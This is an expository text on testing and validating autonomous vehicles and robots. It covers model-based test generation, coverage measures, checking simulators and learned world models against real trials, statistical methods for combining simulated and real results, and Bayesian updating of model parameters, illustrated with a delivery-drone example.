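*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of testing Autoware, an open-source driving system. Autoware passed 6 of the 14 known situations. It hit the pedestrian in 79% of the cases where someone crossed away from a crosswalk. In open traffic it had about 3 crashes per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. The tests also exposed failures nobody had listed, including unexpected stops at certain roundabouts, which Autoware's developers then fixed.

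The simulated human drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the Michigan records. That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the procedure adjusts the drivers' error rates to match crash records. The Autoware result is also weak evidence about commercial robotaxis, which may be far better. But the procedure did find a roundabout fault, which was then fixed, so it can find real problems in a complete driving system.

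### Deriving tests and expected results

A test needs a situation and a pass criterion. A behavioural model, which describes how the system should respond to each input, can supply both. *Complete Agent-driven Model-based System Testing for Autonomous Systems* (Eder, Huang and Peleska, 2021) presents the controller of an autonomous freight train as an example. The controller reads the train's speed and position, its permission to proceed and an obstacle sensor, and commands the engine to accelerate, coast or brake.

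The engineers first draw a six-state diagram of the controller. They then group inputs that have the same effect in the diagram into classes. For instance, if the power is off, the other inputs make no difference, so all power-off cases form one class. This reduces an infinite number of possible inputs to 28 classes. An algorithm then generates about 600 short tests that reach every state, apply every class of input and check which state the controller ends up in. Finally, the engineers pick actual numbers for each class and run the software with them.

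In one test, the train is standing still with no permission to move, and the controller should leave the engine alone. The train then receives permission to travel 10 kilometres, and the controller should accelerate. No test needs more than four steps.

The 600 tests will catch any difference between the software's responses and the diagram's if the software has no extra states and uses the same decision rules as the diagram. Engineers can check both conditions by analysing the source code. They can't check a large neural network this way, so the guarantee suits the ordinary code around it, such as the drone's routine for handling a lost link.

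Eder and colleagues warn that these tests don't represent a realistic journey. Some make the train appear to jump from near its destination to far away, and many end while it is still accelerating. Tests of the whole train need a model of its motion, and experts have to choose sensible routes and endings. They propose how to do this but don't try it on a real train.

Any mistake in the model also leads to mistakes in the expected results. The ten-block model requires the drone to land when it loses its link. A test based on that model would pass a drone that landed on a robot it could see, because the drone did what the model requires. Engineers therefore have to check the safety requirement separately.

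### Tests from traffic rules and crash reports

Engineers can also take tests from documents written for other purposes. Zheng and colleagues describe two tools that do this with general-purpose AI. One of them, TARGET, starts from traffic rules. An AI model translates a rule into a small formal language, and conventional software checks the translation against that language's definition. The software then searches for a suitable stretch of road and fills in details such as speeds to produce a scenario for the simulator. The robotaxi passes if it obeys the rule. For example, a test of a rule about giving way at a junction would need a junction, a vehicle with priority and a check that the robotaxi waited.

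SAFE starts from crash reports, including their road sketches. The AI extracts who was involved, what they did, the conditions and the causes, and SAFE turns this description into scenarios that reproduce the crash or vary it. Zheng and colleagues see the two tools as complementary, because rules describe how a vehicle should behave and crash reports describe what goes wrong in practice.

The structured step in the middle lets people trace a test back to its source and catch malformed or physically impossible scenarios. It can't guarantee that the AI translated the rule correctly, so somebody has to compare the translation with the original. Reports of human drivers' crashes won't include mistakes that only software makes.

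### Deciding what the tests have covered

Once engineers can generate thousands of tests, they need to know when the tests are varied enough. Programmers often measure the share of a program's lines that their tests have run. Neuron coverage applies the same idea to a neural network by measuring the share of its neurons that at least one test has activated. It is easy to calculate, but according to studies that Zheng and colleagues cite, raising it doesn't necessarily reveal more faults. One likely reason is that a change in a picture's lighting can activate new neurons without putting a self-driving car in a new kind of danger.

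Zheng and colleagues propose covering meaningful situations instead. Engineers would list the objects, relations and events that matter, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van, and record which combinations they have tested. They would also include known kinds of failure and give special attention to the limits of safe operation, for example where a perception network's error is close to the largest that the planner can tolerate. The proposal is sensible because it ties coverage to harm, but there is still little evidence that it finds more faults.

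Corso and colleagues describe several ways to measure coverage. Engineers can find the largest gap between tests, calculate how evenly the tests are spread, or track how much coverage each new test adds and stop testing when the gain becomes small.

All such numbers depend on the list of conditions. Suppose the drone's engineers divide wind speed into five bands and distance to the nearest robot into five, and test 20 of the 25 combinations, for 80% coverage. If they then add five levels of daylight to the list, but ran each test at only one level, the same tests of the same drone cover 20 of 125 combinations, or 16%.

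### Testing outside the model

Choosing tests with a model directs testers towards failures that the model's makers could already imagine. Engineers can only rank parameters that the model contains, and a search can only vary the disturbances on its list. If the model does not include pavements, for example, none of these methods will prompt a test for whether a retrained drone tends to hover over them. The more closely test flights follow the model, the less likely testers are to discover this behaviour by accident.

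Exploration inside the simulator doesn't solve this. Liu and colleagues mix ordinary driving into their tests, which protects against a bad guess about which manoeuvres are dangerous, but all the traffic still comes from the same simulator. To find what the simulator leaves out, the operator needs real flights chosen without the model.

No established rule says how many flights to reserve, but the arithmetic of testing without a model gives a starting point. If an unmodelled behaviour occurs on a fraction *s* of deliveries, the operator needs about 3/*s* randomly chosen deliveries to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Out of a budget of 400 flights, reserving 100 would probably reveal a behaviour that occurs on 3% of deliveries, but catching one that occurs on 1% would take about 300. The right number depends on how much harm a surprise could do and how new the system or its surroundings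 are.

The operator should reserve these flights before listing the model-based tests, because a test with a calculated purpose will always look more urgent than one without. They should be a random sample of planned deliveries, at the hours and in the weather in which customers will order. A separate, smaller set of flights could go to people who have not worked on the model, with instructions to try conditions it omits, such as a street market or a building site with a crane.

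A surprise is useful only if someone notices it. If the drone records just link losses and robot positions, its logs will not show the hovering, even after a hundred flights over pavements. The operator should keep video and the full flight path, and have someone review a sample of uneventful flights without a checklist.

Ordinary conditions are worth testing too. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which over 90% of autonomous-vehicle crashes involved no unusual road conditions and no dangerous behaviour beforehand. Most driving takes place in such conditions, so the figure doesn't show that they are more dangerous than others, but a test programme of only unusual cases would miss a large share of the crashes.

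Because the random flights resemble real service, they also count towards the 299 clean deliveries that the operator would need without a model, as long as the drone does not change in the meantime. Flights that engineers picked by hand for their danger do not count, since nobody knows how to weight them.

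## Comparing the model with the world

Bakirtzis and colleagues make approval depend on testing and modelling coming to agree. The operator of the ten-block drone can apply that rule only after somebody decides what counts as agreement, and the best time to decide is before the flights. Once the results are in, it is easy to excuse a bad one, or to adjust the model until it fits and then count the fit as evidence.

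The comparison takes four steps:

1. Freeze the model. Write down its predictions, with ranges, and the largest error the decision can tolerate.
2. Run the same cases in the model and in reality.
3. Measure how far apart the results are.
4. State the version and the conditions for which engineers may rely on the model, and how large its error was there.

On the operator's earlier estimates, with *p* at 4%, the model predicts 0.8 incidents per 100 deliveries, so the real rate could be a quarter higher without exceeding the limit. Over 300 new deliveries, the model predicts about 120 lost links. If it is right, the count should fall between about 99 and 141 in 95% of such trials, and a count of 170 would mean that the model is wrong about the radio. The model also predicts 2.4 incidents, but anything from none to six would be unsurprising. These flights therefore test *p* well but provide little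 evidence about the collision rate.

A simulator allows a closer comparison, because engineers can rebuild a particular flight in it. They record the wind, the robots' movements and the moments when the link failed, then replay these in the simulator while the drone's real software flies the same delivery. They must not feed in the drone's actual path, since the simulator has to predict that. If the conditions didn't match, real flights from a windy week would differ from simulated flights in calm weather even if the simulator were perfect.

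Two real flights under the same conditions also differ a little. Engineers can fly some cases twice to measure how much, and should not attribute a gap of that size between simulation and flight to simulator error.

The final statement might be that, for version 3, simulated flight times were on average within 5% of real ones for daylight flights over the suburb in winds below 8 metres per second. It would not cover night flights, city flights or version 4.

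### Four kinds of agreement

*GigaWorld-1 (2026)*, a study of simulators for testing robots, lists three things that simulated scores should preserve: the ranking of the robots' controllers, their success rates and their pattern of risk. For the drone, it also helps to check whether simulated and real results agree on individual deliveries.

| Agreement on | What it means for the drone | Decision that needs it |
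|---|---|---|
| Averages | Deliveries are late equally often in simulation and in reality | Checking a version against a limit |
| Rankings | The version with the fewest late deliveries in simulation also has the fewest in reality | Choosing which version to develop further |
| Individual outcomes | The same deliveries are late in both | Replacing some real tests with simulated ones |
| Failures | Deliveries go wrong for the same reasons and under the same conditions | Deciding what to repair and where to allow flights |

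A simulator can do well on one of these and badly on another. Suppose 10 of 100 matched deliveries are late in simulation and 10 are late in reality, so the averages agree. If no delivery is late in both, the simulator is useless for predicting which ones will be late. The correlation *ρ* measures how closely the two sets of results rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Here it is −0.11. If nine of the ten late deliveries were the same in both, it would be 0.89.

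A simulator that doubled every version's rate of late deliveries would still rank the versions correctly, but the operator could not use it to check whether a version stays within a limit. A simulator may also correctly predict which deliveries will be late but get the cause wrong. If the simulated delays come from headwinds when the real cause is the radio, engineers may fit stronger motors, which would not fix the problem.

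### Combining simulated and real results

The number of real tests a simulator can replace depends on how well it agrees with reality on individual outcomes. The simplest way to combine simulated and real results is to average many simulated runs, then add the mean difference (real minus simulated) over the cases that were run both ways.

The drone's clearance is the closest it comes to a robot during a delivery. Suppose it averages 6.0 metres over 10,000 simulated deliveries. On 100 matched deliveries, the real average is 5.1 metres and the simulated average is 5.5, so the simulator overestimated the clearance by 0.4 metres. Subtracting this from 6.0 gives a corrected estimate of 5.6 metres. This is higher than the 5.1 measured in flight because the matched deliveries were harder than usual, at least in the simulator.

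The correction removes the simulator's average error, however large, provided that the matched cases and the other simulated cases are random samples of the same deliveries. The remaining uncertainty comes from chance in the 100 matched cases. To calculate it, let *F* be the real result of a case and *G* the simulated result, with standard deviations *σ*F and *σ*G and correlation *ρ*. There are *n* matched cases, and enough other simulated runs that the overall simulated average *μ*G is practically exact. The estimate is

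*F̄* + *β*(*μ*G − *Ḡ*)

where *F̄* and *Ḡ* are the averages over the matched cases and *β* is a weight. Setting *β* to 1 gives the correction in the example, 5.1 + (6.0 − 5.5) = 5.6. The variance of the estimate is

(1/*n*)(*σ*F² − 2*βρσ*F*σ*G + *β*²*σ*G²)

which is smallest when *β* = *ρσ*F/*σ*G. Substituting that weight gives

(*σ*F²/*n*)(1 − *ρ*²)

Without the simulator, the variance would be *σ*F²/*n*. Using the simulator multiplies this variance by 1 − *ρ*², so *n* matched tests estimate the average as precisely as *n*/(1 − *ρ*²) real tests without it.

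| Correlation | Real tests that 100 matched tests are worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 110 |
| 0.5 | 133 |
| 0.7 | 196 |
| 0.9 | 526 |
| 0.99 | about 5,000 |

A mediocre simulator saves little, and most of the benefit comes at correlations above 0.9. If engineers always apply the full correction (setting the weight *β* to 1) and real and simulated results are equally spread out, the variance is multiplied by 2(1 − *ρ*). The simulator therefore contributes nothing at a correlation of 0.5 and makes the estimate worse below that. If engineers use the best weight instead, a simulator uncorrelated with the real results does no harm, because *β* falls to zero.

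The number of simulated runs is always limited. With *k* simulated runs in addition to the *n* matched ones, the factor becomes 1 − *ρ*²*k*/(*n* + *k*). At a correlation of 0.9, 100 matched tests and 100 further simulated runs are equivalent to 168 real tests, compared with 526 if simulation were unlimited.

This method suits quantities that vary from flight to flight, such as clearance or delivery time, but it is much less useful for rare incidents. If none of the 100 matched deliveries has an incident in either reality or simulation, every difference is zero. The formula then gives a correction of zero with no uncertainty, although the real incident rate could easily be 3%. To correct a simulated collision rate, the operator needs data on some real collisions, or on a more frequent event that leads to them.

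### Savings in two sets of experiments

In *Sim2Val*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) derived these variance formulas for testing robots and tried the method on real driving. Their simulator rebuilds recorded scenes and can generate new camera views when the simulated car leaves the recorded path. They had 138 matched runs and 781 simulation-only runs at intersections, and 75 matched runs and 423 simulation-only runs on curvy roads. They measured the distance to the nearest vehicle and how far the car strayed from the centre of its lane.

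The correlations exceeded 0.9, and the variance fell by 69.5% to 82.9%. The largest reduction was for the distance to other vehicles at intersections, where 138 matched runs gave as precise an average as 807 real runs alone would have given. More simulation would have helped further, since 781 extra simulated runs could cut the variance by at most 85%, even with a perfect simulator.

The same researchers gained almost no precision from a simulator of a four-legged robot. They commanded 200 different velocities, measured how well the robot followed each one both in reality and in simulation, and ran another 400 cases only in simulation. The correlation between the simulated and real errors was 0.07, and the variance of the estimate fell by less than 1%. They then used 50 of the matched tests to train a small correction, which predicts the real error from the simulated error and the commanded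 velocity. This raised the correlation to 0.62, enough for 145 matched tests to give as precise an estimate as 200 real tests alone. Including the 50 used for training, the total was 195 tests, only about five fewer than without the simulator.

They also used a simpler simulation, in which the other cars follow fixed paths, to predict the results of one that takes more computation, in which the other cars react. For one measure, in scenes with a long vehicle nearby, 350 reactive runs combined with simpler ones matched the precision of 715 reactive runs alone. A learned correction reduced the 350 to 303.

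Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tested a robot arm that picks up objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They built 3D models of about 120 real objects, each from a photograph, and scored each attempt from 0 for no grasp to 1 for complete success. They estimated the average score across all the objects for a controller that had learned only to pick up a tomato. With 60 objects tested both in reality and in simulation, and up to 700 others tested only in simulation, the correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72, and the method reduced the number of real trials needed by just over 25%. For a more general controller, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction just over 20%.

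The formula predicts a saving of about half at a correlation of 0.72. Badithela and colleagues saved less because they always apply the full correction instead of the best weight, and because they use confidence intervals that are valid even for small samples. They criticise the intervals that Luo and colleagues use, which rely on a variance estimated from a few matched runs. To check those intervals, they treated one simulator as "reality" and found the true average from 400 further cases. The intervals missed the true average too often in some settings, and adding simulated runs could make this worse. An operator who needs to defend a safety limit should accept the smaller saving.

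One of their results shows that a correlation can depend on a single hard condition. The general controller started from four positions, one of them harder than the rest. When they dropped the hard position, the correlation fell from 0.59 to −0.05 and the saving disappeared. The simulator apparently captured the difference between hard and easy starts but could not predict which objects would cause trouble from an easy start. A simulator that captures only the difference between storms and calm weather could mislead the drone's operator in the same way. Its correlation would look good over a year's mixed weather, but it would not help predict flights on calm days.

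To get even these correlations, Badithela and colleagues used the same random seed in the real and simulated runs and, for each real attempt, averaged 20 simulated attempts from slightly different positions. They note that repeated real attempts from the same position can also end differently.

Driving may have produced much better correlations because the scene largely fixes the distance to the next car, and the simulator rebuilds that scene from a recording. A gripper's hold on a toy depends instead on friction and small errors in position. Both methods also need cases drawn at random from the intended use. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that companies tend to collect more data on interesting or dangerous scenes. They also acknowledge that their method estimates only averages, not the worst outcomes.

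### Learned world models as test beds

Building a simulator by hand is slow, so developers increasingly use learned world models, which are usually video generators trained on recordings from robots. Given the current camera images and the robot's next commands, the model generates the images that should follow. The controller reacts to those images as if they were real, and the cycle repeats.

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025) adapted the company's Veo video generator to simulate a two-armed robot. The team compared the model's predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight controllers on five tasks. In familiar settings, with 80 combinations of scene and instruction, the model ranked the controllers accurately but underestimated their success rates.

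The team also edited the starting images to put a coloured cloth behind the task, add soft toys as distractions, or swap in an object the robot had never handled. They then built the same scenes for real. For the best controller, the world model correctly predicted that the distractions would reduce success the least, the cloth more and the new object the most. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, and the ranking error was 0.06, where zero means that every pair of conditions was in the right order. To calculate this error, the team compared each condition with those the world model had ranked in the wrong order relative to it, took the largest real difference in success rate, and averaged these differences across all conditions.

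The same system revealed dangerous behaviour. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and it shut a pair of scissors inside a laptop when told to close the laptop. The team repeated both situations with real props and saw the same behaviour. The success rates needn't be accurate for this use, because testers can check each discovery in reality. The world model was weakest at contact with small objects, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere. Each run lasted only eight seconds, and people had to judge the generated videos.

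Results from 2026 are better still on averages and rankings. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations (2026)*, a world model predicted the success rates of six general-purpose controllers over the same 90 real sessions each, with a correlation of 0.983. The researchers replayed the commands that each controller had given to the real robot, which made the test easier because a bad prediction could not lead the controller into a further mistake. *PrimeSim (2026)* did let controllers react to the generated images. Its world model ranked eight controllers correctly, with an average error of 2.8 percentage points. However, its "real" results came from a conventional simulator, and the wide spread of success rates, from 29% to 85%, made ranking easier.

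World models are much worse at reproducing failures. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of them on 20 two-armed tasks, running each of five controllers 50 times per task. A conventional simulator again supplied the reference results. The study compared how often the controllers succeeded and at which stage they failed. It also repeated the reference runs to see how consistent the simulator's results were.

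| Correlation across controllers | Success rate | Stage of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Reference simulator, run twice | 0.942 | 0.903 |
| World model with the best success-rate correlation | 0.597 | 0.052 |

A correlation of 0.052 is close to what guessing would produce. In one task, a controller failed to grasp the smallest block in 66% of reference runs and failed while placing a block in 16%. In one of the world models, those rates were 6% and 46%. An engineer who relied on that model would have worked on placing blocks when the robot's main problem was picking them up. Across the seven world models, estimates of how often planning mistakes and clumsy execution occurred were off by 16 to 34 percentage points on average.

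Zhang and colleagues also looked for small changes to a scene that made a controller much less reliable. In one case, turning a bottle by 20 degrees cut the success rate from 100% to 0%. Four world models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a fall of only 20 percentage points. Across 60 such changes, 95% of the world models' predictions understated the effect. This is a serious weakness when world models are used to decide which uses to approve, because the operator needs to know where safe conditions end.

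One cause is the training data, which often consists mainly of successful demonstrations. If every recording shows a robot closing its gripper properly and lifting the cup, a network trained on them can predict the lifted cup without relying much on what the gripper does. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) altered the commands from successful recordings, for example to open the gripper too early, and ran them to see which failed. On one set of simulated tasks, a standard world model scored 80% of 484 failures as successes. On a real arm, a world model trained further on successes alone predicted a success-like result for 27 of 30 failed attempts.

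Training on the altered runs lowered the figure for the real arm to 10 of 30 and the figure for the simulated tasks to 30%. On the simulated tasks, however, the share of successes that the world model took for failures rose from 31% to 38%. On a set of longer tasks, the world model was wrong about only 2.5% of failures, but it also took 99% of successes for failures. A simulator that always predicts failure will never miss a failure, so engineers have to check both kinds of mistake.

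*DreamTrue (2026)* found a similar bias in standard world models, which showed robots completing tasks after failed grasps, mainly when the controllers were weak. Training on alternative actions reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 points, so the problem looks partly fixable. Based on the latest results, an operator can trust a good world model to help choose between versions and find situations that may be dangerous, but should not use one to find out how often or why a robot will fail.

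Robotaxi companies want these simulators most for events they cannot stage. Waymo (2026) announced the Waymo World Model, which generates camera images and readings from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. It can start from a real event and continue with generated images, for example of a car coming the wrong way. According to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*, it builds on a general world model trained on a very large and varied set of videos, and its scenes include elephants and tornadoes. Those videos may supply knowledge missing from Waymo's own recordings. But nobody has enough real runs with a tornado to compare with simulated ones and measure how accurate the simulation is. Waymo can check the parts it has data for, such as how lidar behaves in heavy rain, and use the rarer scenes to look for faults, but not to estimate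 how common those faults are.

### Setting three methods against one another

When a simulator and a test disagree, either may be at fault, and a third method can help engineers find out which. In *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, Webster, Western and colleagues (2016) applied a formal model, a simulator and a physical experiment to the same task. A robot called BERT 2 picks up an object and offers it to a person. It should let go only when its sensors show that the person is looking the right way, has a hand in place and is pulling. The strictest target was success in at least 95% of handovers, and a looser target, for research use, was 60%.

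The formal model was probabilistic, and a model checker could search it completely. The simulator ran the robot's real control code with a simulated person. In the experiment, ten trained volunteers each attempted ten handovers.

| Method | First result | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Formal model | almost 100% | 88.0% |
| Simulation | 80% (80 of 100) | 87.8% (439 of 500) |
| Experiment | 88% (88 of 100) | not repeated |

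The simulated robot often dropped the object before the person could take it. The formal model did not include dropping, so it could not have revealed this problem. The simulator, however, overstated how often it happens. The robot dropped the object in about 20% of simulated attempts, but in only 3 of 100 separate trials with the real robot.

The researchers found a subtler mistake when they put measured sensor errors into the formal model. In the experiment, the pressure sensor had failed to register a pull in 7 of 98 handovers and the location sensor had failed in 3, yet the model still predicted almost 100% success. It applied these per-handover error rates separately to each reading and let the robot keep taking readings until it ran out of time, so a later reading could correct a bad one. On the real robot, a sensor that missed a weak pull was likely to keep missing it. When the researchers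 allowed each sensor only one result per handover, the predicted success rate fell to 90%, and adding dropped objects lowered it to 88.2%.

Simulation also found a fault that the experiment had missed. In 1 of 500 runs the control program crashed, because the software that plans the arm's movements did not respond in time and the program could not handle the delay. A fault that occurs once in 500 runs has an 82% chance of not appearing in 100 real runs. Webster and colleagues accept that the delay might happen only on a computer busy with simulation, but they added the crash to the formal model as a precaution.

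Another disagreement came from the wording of a requirement that the robot hand over the object if the person was ready. The simulator's automatic checker counted the person as ready when the sensors reported it, and the robot passed in all 446 cases. People who watched the real volunteers judged readiness for themselves, and the robot passed in 88 of 98. Both results were correct under the definition of "ready" used in each.

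The final agreement between 88.0%, 87.8% and 88% is limited evidence of accuracy, because Webster and colleagues had adjusted the simulator and the formal model to match the experiment. They acknowledge that this overstates the simulator's accuracy. The experiment is also imprecise, since 88 successes in 100 are compatible with a true rate from about 80% to 93%. That range is enough to show that the robot misses the 95% target, but a fair test of the revised models would need new volunteers. The strongest evidence for the approach is the mistakes it uncovered, most of which no single method would have revealed.

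### When the learned component changes

Comparing the drone's simulator with the world measures the simulator's error for one version of the drone in one set of conditions. Retraining the drone can change that error even if nobody touches the simulator, so the operator can't validate the simulator once and then rely on it for every later version.

A retrained drone may fly in places where nobody has checked the simulator. Suppose the old version flew down the middle of each street, and 100 matched flights showed that the simulator predicted its clearance well. The new version has learned to save time by flying close to walls, where the wind swirls. The simulator doesn't model this swirling wind, because the old version never flew close enough to a wall for it to matter. It therefore predicts that the new version is faster and just as safe, and the earlier validation does not reveal the mistake.

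The new version may also depend on different details. A perception network that recognises robots by their shadows will do badly in a simulator with crude lighting, while an earlier network that used their outlines may have been unaffected. Badithela and colleagues note that, with the same robot and simulator, the gap between real and simulated results can vary with the controller. In *PrimeSim*, a world model that the researchers tested for comparison with their own followed the general trend but underestimated the three best controllers by 12, 13 and 18 points. Such a simulator would become less accurate as a developer's controllers improved, and might hide the improvement.

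Choosing versions by their simulated scores adds a further bias. If 20 candidates are equally good in reality, and the simulator's error varies randomly between them with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points, the candidate with the best simulated score will on average look nearly 4 points better than it is. This happens because the operator has picked the candidate whose performance the simulator overestimates most. Training a controller inside the simulator is likely to make the bias worse, because the controller can learn to exploit the simulator's errors.

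Wang and colleagues observe that a simulator's value as evidence depends on how independent it is of the system under test. Retraining a driving network and a world model on the same new recordings could give both the same blind spot.

The operator therefore needs some new matched flights for each version. To choose the first ones, engineers can run the old and new versions on the same simulated deliveries, find the deliveries where the two versions behave most differently, and fly those for real. In the example, this would send the drone close to the walls. They also need a random sample to correct the average.

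Old flight records may still be useful in another way, since Luo and colleagues point out that results from an earlier version can replace simulated ones in their formula. The operator would average the results of the old version's many deliveries, then correct that average by the mean difference between the two versions on deliveries both have flown under similar conditions. If the two versions do well and badly on the same deliveries, the correlation will be high and the operator will need fewer new flights for a precise estimate. Their experiments used only simulations in this role, and they leave methods that adapt to a changing controller for future work.

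## Revising the model from test results

The operator's model predicted about 120 lost links over 300 deliveries. Suppose the drone loses its link 170 times. If the flight logs are accurate, there are four possible explanations, and each requires a different response.

| Explanation | Check | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Calculate how often a correct model would miss by this much, and repeat the test | Leave the model alone |
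| Wrong parameter | See whether one new value fits every block, hour and kind of weather | Re-estimate the parameter |
| Wrong structure | Look for results that no value can fit, or errors that depend on something the model omits | Add the missing state, event or dependence |
| Changed drone or surroundings | Put the results in date order and look for a jump | Set aside the data that the change affects, then re-estimate |

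Chance is an unlikely explanation here, because if the model were correct, 170 or more losses would occur in far fewer than one in 10,000 such trials. Smaller misses need more care. If the operator checks 20 predictions, each with a 95% range, about one result will fall outside its range even if the model is perfect.

Engineers can split the data to find out whether a parameter or the model's structure is wrong. If the five open blocks account for 84 losses and the five built-up ones for 86, a single new *p* of 5.7% fits both. If the split is 20 and 150, *p* is between 0.8% and 2.1% in the open blocks and between 8.5% and 11.6% in the built-up ones, so the model needs at least two values. If most of the extra losses came in the last month, something has probably changed. Flying the old version of the drone again would help show what changed. If that version now loses its link more often too,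 the cause is in the surroundings.

*Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) turns the split-data check into a general test. Each measured frequency restricts the values that the model's parameters can take. If no set of values satisfies all the restrictions, the data contradict the model's structure. The test rejects a correct structure no more often than an error rate that the engineers choose, such as 1 time in 1,000. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a wrong structure can also pass when there are too few data to contradict it.

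### Updating a parameter

Engineers can update *p* by the same Bayesian method that assessors use for failure rates. The usual prior for a probability like *p* is a beta distribution with two parameters, *a* and *b*, which act roughly like counts of earlier crossings with and without a loss. After *k* losses in *n* crossings, *a* becomes *a* + *k* and *b* becomes *b* + *n* − *k*. Starting with both at 1 treats every value of *p* as equally likely.

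Suppose the operator now tests the suburb and the city separately, starting from that neutral prior. The last two rows show what the model's formula gives for these results, with *q* still at 2%.

| | Suburb | City |
|---|---|---|
| Block crossings | 400 | 100 |
| Lost links | 8 | 9 |
| Observed rate | 2% | 9% |
| 95% upper bound on *p* | 3.6% | 15% |
| Incidents per 100 deliveries at the observed rate | 0.4 | 1.8 |
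| Incidents per 100 deliveries at the upper bound | 0.7 | 3.0 |

The suburb passes, because even the upper bound on *p* keeps the drone within the limit of 1 incident per 100 deliveries. The city fails on both figures. The city flights don't quite prove that the drone is too dangerous there, since a drone with *p* exactly at the 5% limit would lose its link nine or more times in 100 crossings about 6% of the time. But the operator has to show that the drone is safe enough, and these data suggest that it isn't.

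### When the structure is wrong

The suburb passes only if a robot is underneath the drone 2% of the time *when the link fails*. To check this, the operator flies 300 more suburban deliveries with a downward-facing camera and records in every block whether the link fails and whether a robot is underneath.

| | Crossings | Robot underneath | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link lost | 60 | 6 | 10% |
| Link kept | 2,940 | 54 | 1.8% |
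| All crossings | 3,000 | 60 | 2% |

The drone lost its link in 2% of blocks and a robot was underneath in 2% of blocks, both exactly as in the model. But the robots tend to wait where the signal is weak, so *q* at the moment of a loss is about 10% (6 of 60 losses). The suburban risk is then 1 − (1 − 0.02 × 0.10)¹⁰, or 2 incidents per 100 deliveries, five times what the model predicted at the same *p*. If *q* at the moment of a loss were really 2%, a robot would be underneath in six or more of 60 losses only about once in 800 trials.

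More data on *p* or on the average *q* could never have shown this. After a million crossings, the operator would know that *p* was 2.0%, but the model would still predict 0.4 incidents per 100 deliveries, with a very narrow range around that wrong answer. The operator had to record *p* and *q* together, and needed enough losses to see the pattern. The first 400 crossings had only eight losses, and the chance of finding no robot under any of them was 43%.

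The quickest repair is to replace *q* with its value at the moment of a loss. That lowers the limit on *p* from 5% to 1%, and the suburb no longer qualifies. The new value is uncertain, with a 95% range from about 4% to 21%, so the true risk could be between 0.8 and 4 incidents per 100 deliveries. A better repair adds the weak-signal spots to the model as separate places. Engineers could then predict what would happen if the robots' owner moved the waiting places, or if the drone took a route that avoids them.

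After the correction, the model also saves much less testing. With *p* at 2%, the drone meets its limit only if *q* at the moment of a loss is below about 5%. To show that with 95% confidence, the operator would need 59 lost links in a row with no robot underneath, which would take about 295 deliveries, compared with 299 for testing without a model. The model had seemed to need less testing because it assumed that lost links and robots were unrelated. The operator can recover some of the saving by measuring the cause directly, for instance by carrying a radio receiver through the streets to map the weak spots and then watching where the robots wait.

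### Uncertain parameters in larger models

In the ten-block drone, a higher *p* always means more incidents, so the operator need only check the upper end of its range. In a larger model, the same change may help in one state and hurt in another. Model checkers deal with this by assuming the worst probabilities that the ranges allow. The equation for the chance of success from state *s* becomes

*x*(*s*) = max over actions *a* of [ min over allowed P of Σ P(*s*, *a*, *s*′) *x*(*s*′) ]

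The system picks the action that does best when each action is evaluated with the least favourable probabilities within the ranges. A policy chosen this way is called robust.

Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots*, calculate such ranges while a robot works. For events that happen regularly, they start with a range of prior rates *λ*₀ and a range of weights *t*₀, which express how much past observation the prior is worth. After *n* events in time *t*, each combination gives the estimate

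(*t*₀*λ*₀ + *n*) / (*t*₀ + *t*)

and the method reports the lowest and highest results. Count each block crossing as one unit of time, and suppose the operator expects a loss rate of 1% to 4% and treats that belief as worth 50 to 200 crossings. If the next 100 crossings bring two losses, the range narrows to between 1.3% and 3.3%. If they bring nine, it moves and widens, to between 3.7% and 7.3%. The widening is useful because it warns that the new data conflict with what the operator believed.

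In the second result, the observed rate of 9% lies outside the new range because the prior still pulls the estimate down. The range covers disagreement about the prior, but it is a range of average estimates, so it leaves out much of the random variation in a small sample. The 15% upper bound from the neutral prior is therefore safer for a decision about the city.

For events that should never happen, such as the robot wrecking the equipment it is cleaning, Zhao and colleagues extend the conservative Bayesian method that assessors use for new versions. An expert gives a few partial beliefs about the event's rate, for example 88% confidence that it is below some level. Each hour without the event makes high rates less plausible, and the method gives the lowest and highest estimates of the rate that fit both the beliefs and the record.

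Both methods were tried in a simulation of an underwater robot that inspects and cleans six chains anchoring floating wind turbines. The chance of a catastrophic failure had to stay below 5%, and the robot had to keep enough energy to finish. At the third chain, all eight plans that included cleaning it met these requirements. The first cleaning attempt failed, which used energy and lowered the estimated reliability of cleaning, so only seven plans still met them. After a second failure, five did. The third attempt succeeded. The trial shows that a robot can update its model and recheck its plans during a mission. It is weak evidence that the ranges are right, because it covered one simulated mission and the model's structure never changed. The number of plans to check also doubles with each extra chain.

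Old data create a different problem when the surroundings change. Suppose the operator has data from 3,000 crossings with *p* at 2%, and a new building then raises *p* to 6%. If the operator pools all the data, the estimate will take another 9,000 crossings to reach 5%. *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Parker and colleagues, 2022) caps the weight given to old data. With that weight capped at 300 crossings and an update every 300 crossings, the estimate would reach 4% after one update and 5% after two. However, the estimate never becomes very precise, because it always rests on a few hundred crossings.

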